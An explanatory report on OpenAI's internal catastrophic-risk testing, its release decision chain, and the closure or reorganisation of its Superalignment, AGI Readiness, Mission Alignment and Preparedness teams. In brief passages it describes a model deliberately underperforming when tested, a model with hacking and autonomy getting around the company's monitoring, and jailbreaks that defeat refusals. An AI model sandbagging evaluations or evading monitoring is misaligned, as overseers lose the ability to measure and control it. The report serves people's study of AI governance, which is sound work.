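# Closing and reorganising the teams that test AI models for catastrophic risk inside AI companies

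## What an internal catastrophic-risk team does and who decides on release

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had disbanded its Preparedness team, which tested new AI models for abilities that could cause mass harm. OpenAI denied this. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that neither side disputed that separate senior staff now ran the work on biology and the work on cyberattacks.

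How much closing or reorganising a team matters depends on what the team did and who had to act on its findings. Several companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) employ people to look for catastrophic risk before a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It is the company's safety framework, a set of published rules that tie what a model can do to the protections it needs and to the decision on release. Anthropic and Meta had published similar rules by then, and OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's had informed its criteria and that its own internal reports parallel Anthropic's. OpenAI's rules are a useful example because they set out the chain of decisions up to the board.

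### The work

The team starts by writing a threat model, which describes how a disaster could come about: who attempts it, what they lack, and which missing piece an AI model could supply. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path to severe harm, the ability involved must be measurable, and the harm must reach the required scale. The harm must also have been out of reach without frontier AI (OpenAI's example of a baseline is the tools of 2021), and it must be immediate or beyond remedy. In April 2025, three fields qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research.

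Each threat model leads to capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are required. OpenAI has two, High and Critical. A model at High significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, while a model at Critical opens a route with no ready precedent. In biology, High means that the model gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what they could have done with the tools of 2021. So a model can know a great deal of microbiology and stay below High if a beginner with a search engine would have got just as far.

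Capability evaluations then test whether a model has reached a threshold. Most are automated so that testing can keep pace with OpenAI's frequent releases. They measure proxies for the real danger, such as skill at troubleshooting laboratory processes. Before testing, the testers give each evaluation an "indicative threshold", a score which suggests that the model may have reached the capability threshold. Slower, more expensive studies, which OpenAI calls deep dives, check whether the proxies reflect the real danger. These can include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators.

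Drawing out a model's full ability, which specialists call elicitation, is the delicate part of testing. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests will score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge even if it has that knowledge. OpenAI's testers are therefore supposed to use a variant that almost never refuses, at its highest settings, with the best available scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). If the company plans to publish the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the testers should also try retraining it as an attacker would. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since somebody may later find a better technique. A model may also deliberately underperform when tested, so the rules require either a method that overcomes this or a conservative upper estimate of the model's ability. All of this takes skill and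 time, and outsiders can't easily tell when testers lacked either, because a low score could come from a weak effort or a weak model.

Testing safeguards is a separate job. Safeguards are measures that keep a dangerous ability from causing harm, such as refusals, monitoring or restricted access. Testers examine what an attacker can get past them. They can count successful jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's refusals), measure how long the company takes to patch a known jailbreak, or count the accounts a banned user manages to open.

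When OpenAI (2023) launched the first version of the framework, it gave this work to the Preparedness team by name, along with forecasting future risks, running safety drills and reporting regularly to the company's advisers. In the 2025 version, the company wrote only that "our team" develops or adopts the evaluations. It assigned specific duties to the advisory group, the chief executive and the board, so it could in principle follow the 2025 rules fully without a Preparedness team.

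### One imaginary model under the April 2025 rules

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model called Heron and wants to offer it in ChatGPT. The rules apply because they cover every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. They also cover major AI agents used only internally, and existing models whose conditions of use change significantly. If it is unclear whether the rules apply, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which OpenAI describes as a cross-functional team of internal safety leaders, decides.

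The testers run the automated evaluations in all three fields. In this example, Heron stays well below the indicative thresholds for cyberattacks and AI research, but it scores 71% on a set of laboratory questions with an indicative threshold of 60%. The testers write up the results in a Capabilities Report for SAG, along with anything that affects how to interpret them. Whatever the score, SAG can find that Heron has crossed the High threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. Here it asks for a deep dive. Outside biologists confirm that the model gives novices real help, and SAG rates Heron High in biology.

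If a model is rated High in this field, OpenAI must have security controls that protect it from theft and tampering, and must have safeguards against misuse in place before outsiders get access. A High rating for cyberattacks would also require safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully during large-scale use inside the company.

In all three fields, a Critical finding requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. In April 2025 it had specified none, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. The first real case came on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development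 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, listed monitoring and isolation measures that the company had already imposed on Astra, but still described changing the framework as a future task. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that the model did meet the threshold. Two days later it released Astra with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened protections.

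Heron is only High, so the next document is the Safeguards Report. Its writers list the ways Heron could contribute to severe harm once released, match each to particular safeguards, give evidence of how well those work, estimate the remaining risk and note weaknesses in their own information. They might argue that Heron refuses reliably even under attack, that monitors would catch a malicious user early enough, or that only trustworthy customers will have access to the riskiest functions. OpenAI requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but doesn't specify how good the evidence has to be, so SAG has to decide what is sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but objects that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

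After reading both reports, SAG can recommend release or ask for more testing of the safeguards. If it finds the safeguards inadequate, it can recommend stronger ones or a different kind of release, such as to a small group of vetted laboratories. OpenAI asks SAG to keep its demands as targeted and non-disruptive as possible. SAG also considers what competitors have already released. If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and stays more protective than the competitor.

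The recommendation on Heron then goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which the rules define as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review the decision and demand reports. If Heron goes out as a major release, OpenAI has also committed to publishing the scope of the tests, the evaluations in each tracked field, its reasons for releasing the model and, because Heron is past the High threshold, information on the safeguards. It may redact or summarise this material to protect safety or intellectual property.

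### Who can stop a release

The chief executive or their delegate appoints SAG's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, which leadership can renew, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. Under OpenAI's rules, SAG has no power to "filibuster" a release by withholding its view, because leadership can decide without it. Leadership also controls the resources for carrying out the framework.

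Only the board ranks above the chief executive. The rules give the SSC "visibility into processes" and the right to information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. But a release does not require the SSC's approval. The board can reverse a decision only if directors learn of a problem, and most of what they learn presumably comes from the management whose decision they are checking.

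So the evaluators cannot veto a release. They influence the decision by producing evidence that is awkward to overrule. OpenAI promises to document the reports that reach SAG and SAG's decisions and reasoning. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations, and can report suspected breaches of the rules. A chief executive who releases a model against advice therefore leaves a record that colleagues and directors can find. If the testers never produce an unwelcome result, the chief executive has nothing to overrule and no disagreement is recorded.

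### Why companies set such teams up

One reason is that they have promised to. In July 2023 OpenAI made voluntary public commitments on AI safety, and that December it presented the framework as one way of meeting them. It had already announced, in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit, that it was "standing up a dedicated team". OpenAI (2025) again pointed to the Preparedness team and to SAG in an update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris summit of February 2025. It is harder for a company to close a team quietly after citing it to governments as proof of good conduct.

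Legal duties came later, and they help explain why companies continue the work more than why OpenAI began it. In May 2026 the company published a second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It defines a severe risk as a foreseeable risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident, a far lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's. In the accompanying notice, OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach. The new document refers readers to that framework for the details of release decisions, so the chain that Heron went through is part of what OpenAI tells regulators about itself.

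Testing for catastrophic risk also takes expertise. An engineer who ships chatbot features does not usually know which step in growing a pathogen most amateurs fail at, and a test written without that knowledge may measure the wrong thing. Domain experts wrote OpenAI's biological evaluations, which follow five stages, from the idea of a weapon through acquisition, magnification and formulation to release. Even a specialist team needs outside help. OpenAI reports in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers worked on its GPT-4o model before launch. The company still needs staff who know which experts to ask and how to interpret their answers.

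Recruitment is the least documented motive. A biosecurity specialist would probably rather join a group with a name, a head and a mandate than be the only such specialist on a product team. OpenAI used the job of running Preparedness to recruit from a rival in February 2026, when it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, according to TNW.

### Five changes that headlines run together

"Company scraps safety team" can describe at least five different events, and they put different parts of the chain at risk.

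Closing a team outright threatens the tests that inform release decisions. If the tests are nobody's main job, threat models go out of date and automated evaluations become too easy to tell one strong model from the next. SAG would still meet and the chief executive would still decide, but with weaker evidence. Signs of decline may appear in the system card, the document in which a company reports a model's safety tests at release. It would be a bad sign if a tracked field disappeared from the card, or if the tests stayed the same over several generations of models. Some changes are easy to follow. In the dated change log of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI (2026) recorded on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as intended) and added results from the new versions. But companies publish a card only when they release a model, so evidence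 of decline may appear months after a team closes.

If a company splits the duties by subject, every test may survive, but the judgement that combines their results could weaken. In an example from OpenAI's own rules, a model with strong hacking skills that can also act for long periods without direction might get around the company's monitoring, and so compromise its ability to track every other risk. A biology lead and a cyber lead can each do careful work and leave that combination to the other. TNW makes this objection to the 2026 arrangement, arguing that no single team has an overall view of the risks. OpenAI answered that the subject leads all report to one head of safety, which would place the combined judgement with that person. Specialists can also do better work in their own fields, and in 2023 OpenAI gave the use of "domain-specific talent" as a reason for sorting risks into categories.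 A system card with an overall assessment across fields would be some evidence that someone still makes the combined judgement, and a named person responsible for it would be better.

Merging the evaluators into a research or product group could weaken elicitation, because people who share a deadline with the model's builders have a reason to stop testing once the score is comfortably low. But they would also work beside the engineers who know the model best, and may get access weeks sooner to a variant that doesn't refuse requests. Outsiders can check whether a system card discloses which variant and tools the testers used and whether anyone independent repeated the work. The strongest evidence of weak elicitation would be an outside evaluator getting much more out of a model than the company's staff did.

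A company can change whom its evaluators report to without changing the staff, the tests or the budget. The risk is then that bad news won't get from the person who finds a problem to the person who can delay a launch, and this is where public evidence is scarcest. OpenAI has promised to present material updates of its governance document to the SSC and to publish them, with reasons, within 30 days. But neither that document nor the Preparedness Framework specifies whom the evaluators report to, so the company could move them without editing either. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces before release, so they have not been well placed to notice such a move. That has begun to change. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced that Apollo Research, METR,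 Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside, under protocols that include discussions with employees.

Replacing the head is the easiest change to see but the least informative by itself, since the new head may be better than the old one. The danger is a loss of standing. Someone who has run the tests through several launches can tell a chief executive that a result is unusual, but a newcomer or temporary stand-in may not be believed. The post also carries a small formal power at OpenAI, which lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to its governance document. A long vacancy while the company keeps releasing models would be more worrying than a quick succession, and so would a departing head who cites pressure over test results.

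## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI founded its Superalignment team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and disbanded it in May 2024, two years before the dispute over Preparedness. The team did safety research. It didn't run pre-release tests and had no say in whether a release went ahead.

### The task and the plan

*Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, 2023) explained why the company expected its existing methods to fail on far more capable systems. Those methods included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce answers that score well. This works only while people can tell good answers from bad ones. A rater can check a summary of a news article, but no rater can be sure that a million lines of software written by a model contain no hidden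 flaw, so the training may reward work that only looks right.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a human, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it work on aligning stronger systems. The team first needed a way to train models on tasks that people can't judge, which it hoped to find by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It then had to check the resulting model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in the model's internal workings. To test the procedure, the researchers would deliberately train misaligned models and see whether their techniques caught the worst of them. OpenAI gave itself four years, and would count the problem as solved only if its evidence convinced other researchers in the field.

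Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, led the Superalignment team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They brought in the company's previous alignment team and researchers from other groups. OpenAI described their work as an addition to its existing work to make current models such as ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse. The Preparedness team ran alongside Superalignment.

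In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a less powerful model successfully controlled a more powerful one, a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than they are. But a source familiar with the team said that a shortage of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*).

### The closure in May 2024

Sutskever had lost his influence six months earlier. In November 2023, as a member of OpenAI's board, he voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and Altman returned. Sutskever then left the board. Kahn's sources said he never came back to work and had no further role in directing the team, which left Leike to run it.

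OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure on 14 May 2024. In his leaving statement, he said he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" (Fortune, 2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system as capable as a person in every area.

Leike resigned the same week and was much less complimentary. On 17 May he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. In posts quoted in Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), he argued that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, and listed security, monitoring and preparedness among the neglected subjects. He ended by asking his colleagues to act with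 the gravity their work deserved and telling them he was counting on them to change the culture (Goldman, 2024).

News of the closure also broke that Friday. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports that OpenAI told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research instead of keeping it as a standalone team. In Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said the change had begun "weeks ago", before either leader's exit became public. Kahn reports that both leaders left and that OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had begun moving the work before it told the staff. A merger already under way for weeks would suggest that OpenAI wanted to organise its research differently, while one that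 followed the two resignations may just mean that nobody was left to lead the team.

John Schulman, another cofounder, became scientific lead for alignment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Dissolves ‘Superalignment Team,’ Distributes AI Safety Efforts Across Organization*. He held the role for less than three months; Fortune (2024) reported his departure in early August. Later that month, a Fortune (2024) article on the loss of safety researchers named seven others who had left, including Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. By the end of the summer, OpenAI had lost Schulman and both of the team's founding leaders. It is hard to establish from outside how much of the research continued, because the remaining staff no longer formed a separate group.

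Altman's first reply to Leike was brief and conciliatory. He agreed that OpenAI had "a lot more to do" and promised a longer post. He and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both signed that post, which appeared on Saturday 18 May. Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* reproduces the full text. They cited the Preparedness Framework and the work that had gone into releasing GPT-4 safely, and said they expected the future to be harder than the past. They weren't sure when OpenAI would reach its "safety bar for releases", and said it was fine if that caused delays. They also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales", but did not respond to Leike's complaint about computing power.

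Kahn interpreted the statement as a shift of emphasis from theories about controlling future models to testing the models then in development. On that reading, release evaluations were likely to benefit from the closure. The closure didn't directly remove any of their tests, since Superalignment had not been running them. Leike's mention of preparedness and monitoring gives some reason to doubt that the evaluations benefited much, but he gave no example of a test that OpenAI had skipped or rushed.

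A slower kind of damage seems more plausible. Evaluators need ways to catch a model that deliberately underperforms, and Superalignment's plan to train misaligned models and then try to detect them addressed a closely related problem. If that work slowed after May 2024, later evaluators would have had weaker tools as a result, and the loss wouldn't appear in a system card.

### The promise of 20%

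When OpenAI founded the team, it promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. Compute means computing power, chiefly the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by 5 July 2023, and the company had until July 2027 to use it. OpenAI committed the compute to the research problem, not strictly to the team. It called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute.

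One of Kahn's sources said the company never settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of it in the fourth.

Suppose the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023 came to 100 units a year, and that its total then doubled every year. The doubling rate is invented to keep the sums easy.

| Year from July | Total compute | If safety gets 20 units a year | If safety gets 5 units a year |
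|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| All four years | 1,500 | 80 units, or 5.3% | 20 units, or 1.3% |

The share halves each year because the promised amount stays fixed while the total doubles. Someone who took the promise to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing power would expect 300 units over the period, but the more generous version provides 80 and the less generous one 20. Faster growth would shrink both shares further.

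All six people who spoke to Kahn said the team received far less than 20% of even the July 2023 amount. OpenAI gave it an ordinary allocation in a budget that the company reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budgets could ask for "flex" compute, but senior managers routinely refused Superalignment's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and the sources said others, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. Five sources said access got worse after the attempt to remove Altman, while one said the team had struggled to get compute from the start. They also thought Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing in the company to secure more. OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

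In April 2026, The New Yorker reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on its oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's investigation. The investigation drew on internal memos that Sutskever had compiled and on more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, a former safety lead at OpenAI who now runs its competitor Anthropic. Both men had fallen out with Altman, so their judgements of him need some caution, but the allocation figure is consistent with what Kahn's sources had described two years earlier.

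The least generous even split would have given the team 5% a year of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. A the figure of 1% to 2% is well below that if it is a share of the same total, but it might not be if it is a share of everything the company was running by spring 2024. If the total had tripled by then, 5% of the original amount would be about 1.7% of the new one. A schedule that left most of the computing power to the fourth year would also allow such a low figure at first, but OpenAI disbanded the team before its first year was up.

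In a letter of 22 July 2024 published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz (2024), five senators asked whether OpenAI would honour its promise of computing power and, if not, what share it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that OpenAI continued to uphold the promise and had always intended it for safety work across the whole company, not for one team. Altman repeated this the next day in a post that NDTV reproduced, writing of "safety efforts across the entire company". Neither man said how much computing power OpenAI had given to safety work so far, or disputed how little the team had received.

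Kwon had a point about the team, because the 2023 announcement did expect others to contribute. But "safety efforts" is much broader than the original purpose. In 2023 OpenAI had promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and had distinguished the new team's research from its existing work on the safety of current models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that overhead for new monitoring the company introduced in August 2026. Although this is hardly the work that the researchers recruited in 2023 had in mind, it would presumably count as a safety effort.

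There is good evidence that the team never received what outsiders, and apparently its own members, thought OpenAI had promised. It's less clear that the company has broken the literal promise, which runs until July 2027. Even then, outsiders will struggle to check whether OpenAI kept it. ConductAtlas, which annotates companies' published policies, points out that an OpenAI safety page repeats the 20% commitment without defining how the company measures compute, what period the commitment covers or how anyone could verify it.

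The New Yorker also asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to Tech Brew, a company representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's remark may reflect OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't accurately describe the research that exists. When OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute, it also mentioned its internal alignment research and argued that companies like itself were uniquely placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power.

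### What former staff were free to say

Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. The company had required departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. OpenAI could take back shares they had already earned if they broke the agreement or even acknowledged that it existed, and anyone who refused to sign would also forfeit those shares. Former employees' silence or warm farewells were therefore weak evidence that they had no concerns.

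The news site Vox exposed the terms in the month of the closure. Altman replied that he hadn't known about the provision on equity and should have. The Decoder reported that he called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running OpenAI. He said the company had never taken back anyone's shares. According to LatestLY, he later announced that OpenAI had that May voided the non-disparagement terms and the provisions on cancelling equity. In his letter to the senators, Kwon kept one exception, for agreements in which both sides had promised not to disparage each other.

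The senators had also asked about tender offers, in which a private company lets employees sell their shares. OpenAI could in principle punish a critic by excluding them from a sale, without cancelling any of their shares. Kwon repeated that the company had never cancelled vested equity, which did not answer the question about tender offers.

On 4 June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a right to warn about the risks of advanced AI. They said confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the organisers, had worked on governance at OpenAI and quit that April after losing trust in its leaders. He told The New York Times that the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI.

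Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic but found the charges thin. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the newspaper was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied at the time. The signatories said their agreements stopped them from being more specific, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the missing details were damning or didn't exist. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed debate, and it set up an anonymous hotline for employees. AI whistleblowers gained legal protection later.

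In September 2024 William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He credited OpenAI with pioneering parts of the testing for dangerous abilities, but said it had repeatedly put deployment ahead of rigour.

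## OpenAI's AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, 2024 to 2026

Five months after disbanding Superalignment, OpenAI closed AGI Readiness, a team that mainly gave advice. Some of its projects moved to Mission Alignment, a team OpenAI had created a month earlier and kept until early 2026. Press counts of OpenAI's disbanded safety teams often include both, although neither leader described their team as running the tests that inform decisions to release a model.

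### AGI Readiness

Miles Brundage announced on 23 October 2024 that he was leaving OpenAI after more than six years. He was Senior Advisor for AGI Readiness and had previously been head of policy research. Fortune (2024) described his team's task as thinking about policies to help the company and society prepare for AGI.

In *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next*, Brundage divided readiness into OpenAI's ability to handle increasingly powerful systems and the world's ability to manage them, including by regulating OpenAI. He advised the company's executives and board. One of his sub-teams studied economics, and others had been developing a scale of AI levels, because Brundage thought the term AGI suggested too sharp a line between having it and not having it. He credited the two teams he had led, Policy Research and then AGI Readiness, with starting OpenAI's external red teaming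 (paying outsiders to attack a model to find its faults) and with driving its first several system cards.

He left partly to publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He also wanted to be less biased, and thought people were right to question policy ideas from companies with money at stake. He felt he had done much of what he set out to do, and had already told the executives and the board where he saw gaps. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most.

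Fortune reported that Brundage had accused OpenAI of placing increasingly restrictive limits on his published research. In his own, milder account, he hadn't always agreed with the company's stance on reviewing publications, but he considered some constraints reasonable and had helped write several versions of the policy.

Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, suspected that Brundage was more frustrated than his essay suggested. He quoted an observer who reasoned that Brundage would surely have more to tell the executives in future, so if he had finished advising them, he must have seen that they weren't listening. Lovely also suggested that Brundage may have held back because public complaints, though they put pressure on a company, may deter safety-minded people from joining. This is plausible but hard to test, since Brundage would have written much the same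 essay if he had few grievances, which Lovely conceded was possible.

Brundage said that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world wasn't ready either. He didn't think OpenAI's leadership would find this controversial. This is his account of the leaders' opinion rather than a statement by any of them, though he was well placed to know it.

OpenAI had not built AGI in October 2024, so it could be unready for AGI and still be on schedule. Brundage treated whether the company was on track as a separate question, and wrote that the answer would depend on its safety and security culture, on regulation, and on how difficult safety turned out to be. He counted recent additions to the board as steps in the right direction, but thought the remaining gaps were large enough that he would work on AI policy for the rest of his career.

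The economics sub-team moved to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist, whose role, OpenAI said, was to research how AI affects growth, jobs and the labour market. The company spread the other staff among existing teams, and Brundage worked with Joshua Achiam, the head of Mission Alignment, to transfer some projects to Achiam's team. Brundage didn't explain why OpenAI was dispersing the team instead of appointing a new head. It is also unclear who took over the job of telling the board where the company fell short.

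A policy researcher who had worked closely with Brundage later left too, citing his departure and the end of AGI Readiness. The researcher's work had included policy on tests for dangerous capabilities. In a farewell message to colleagues, the researcher expressed regret that they saw no place inside OpenAI to continue that kind of work.

### What Mission Alignment was for

Sam Altman announced Achiam's appointment on 25 September 2024, the same day that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced her departure. Achiam had joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on safety research. According to a copy of Altman's note on Coinlive, Achiam's new role was to work across the whole company. Weights & Biases, a maker of software for AI developers, described the job at the time as keeping OpenAI's culture and operations in line with its mission of building AGI that benefits humanity.

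After the Mission Alignment team closed, accounts of its purpose differed. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, which broke the news in February 2026, reported that the company had created the team to promote its mission. A spokesperson quoted by Data Phoenix called it "a support function to help employees and the public understand our mission". But Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, described a team formed to keep the company's models safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. Data Phoenix combined the two accounts, describing the effort to keep internal operations true to the mission as one part of safe development.

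OpenAI had a reason to play down a team it had just closed, so descriptions from before the closure are better evidence of the team's role. At an online event in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) introduced Achiam as supporting the company "in defining and evangelizing the mission". The host thanked his team for its work with philanthropists, academics and the outside experts who belong to the company's forum. When the discussion turned to safety, Achiam said that the board's Safety and Security Committee had authority over releases and safety standards. He did not say that his own team had any part in those decisions.

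These details support the company's description over Panda's, but "support function" is too narrow. At another event in February 2026, hosted by OpenAI (2026), Achiam said he had concentrated on international security, on how philanthropies could use AI, and on new kinds of risk that "might go beyond present-day safety frameworks". The last is a safety subject, because if OpenAI's framework has no category for a danger, its testers may have no test for it either, and someone has to notice. But anticipating new risks is very different from checking whether a particular model is safe to release.

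The name probably caused some of the confusion. In AI research, alignment usually means getting a model to behave as intended, whereas Mission Alignment was about holding a company to its purpose. OpenAI has a separate team for alignment research. After Mission Alignment closed, OpenAI still had a job page listed for that team, seeking researchers who wanted to develop models that are "trustworthy, safe, and reliable". Panda had described the purpose of Achiam's group in very similar terms.

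Platformer reported that OpenAI had transferred Mission Alignment's seven employees to other teams, while other outlets put the number at six or seven. The company called the change a routine reorganisation of the kind that happens in a fast-moving business. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, an OpenAI spokesperson couldn't say where the staff had gone but said they were doing similar work.

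Achiam became chief futurist, a job he called "novel and experimental". In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he wrote that he would study how the world will change in response to AI, working with Jason Pruet, a physicist who had worked in the US national laboratories and the intelligence community. They hoped to publish something about every two weeks, and Achiam had already co-written a paper on how AI could alter international security. He had left OpenAI by mid-August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

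### Counting the closed teams

Coverage of each new departure or closure refers back to earlier ones. When the head of safety systems left in July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) described the news as part of a "long line of safety exits and team disbandments". Data Phoenix called Mission Alignment the second mission-focused team OpenAI had dissolved, after Superalignment, and left out AGI Readiness. Calcalist named AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of the Preparedness team, although OpenAI set up Preparedness in 2023, a year before Mission Alignment.

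Counting Preparedness, there are four teams with quite different jobs. The table also includes Safety Systems and Strategic Futures for comparison. Safety Systems is meant to ensure that the company can release its most capable models responsibly, according to OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research*. Strategic Futures is a policy team that OpenAI created in 2026.

| Team | Function | Part in testing models for release | What happened |
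|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI more capable than people | None | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 and moved the work into research |
| AGI Readiness | Advice to executives and the board; policy and economic research | None known, though Brundage's teams started external red teaming and the first system cards | OpenAI dispersed it in October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the mission, outreach, and study of long-term effects | None known | OpenAI dispersed it by February 2026 |
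| Preparedness | Capability evaluations for catastrophic risk | Ran them | The Financial Times reported its closure in August 2026; OpenAI denies it |
| Safety Systems | Making models safe to release | Direct role in releases | OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice president in July 2026 |
| Strategic Futures | Policy research and advice, including on catastrophic risk | None known | OpenAI created it in 2026 |

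Of the four teams in the tally, only Preparedness had the job of evaluating models for catastrophic risk, and no closure before 2026 removed a team with that job. The number of disbanded safety teams is therefore a poor measure of how much testing OpenAI has lost.

Outsiders now judge a release partly by its external red teaming and system card, and at OpenAI both practices came out of a policy group. Closing such a group wouldn't remove a test from the next system card, but it might make the company slower to develop new practices like these.

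### Whose job is it to give advice?

OpenAI holds that this work belongs throughout the company, and the spokesperson said that what Mission Alignment did was now part of everyone's work, according to dev.ua. There is a reasonable case for this. OpenAI had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, according to The Obsolete Newsletter, and seven people could hardly keep all of them committed to the mission. A separate team might also lead other employees to think the mission was not their responsibility.

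The company can also point to its legal structure. At the October 2025 event, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, explained that the Safety and Security Committee sits within the nonprofit that oversees the business. Its directors therefore have a legal duty to decide safety questions in the way that furthers the mission (OpenAI published the discussion). That duty applies whether or not the company has a mission team, but directors still need people to tell them about problems, as Brundage did until October 2024.

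The objection is that nobody will give advice unless it is someone's job. Brundage's parting message to his colleagues, reproduced by The Obsolete Newsletter, offers support for both sides. He told them that everyone had an obligation to speak up and that people almost always overestimate the downsides. But he said this because some of them had told him they were sad to see him go, as he had often been willing to raise concerns. They seem to have been relying on him to do so.

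An episode in March 2025 shows the sort of question an internal adviser might have asked. In a post about its approach to safety, OpenAI had explained that it at first withheld GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was weak by later standards, because it expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap. It had therefore treated the systems of the day with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". The company now preferred iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, watching how people use them and improving the safeguards.

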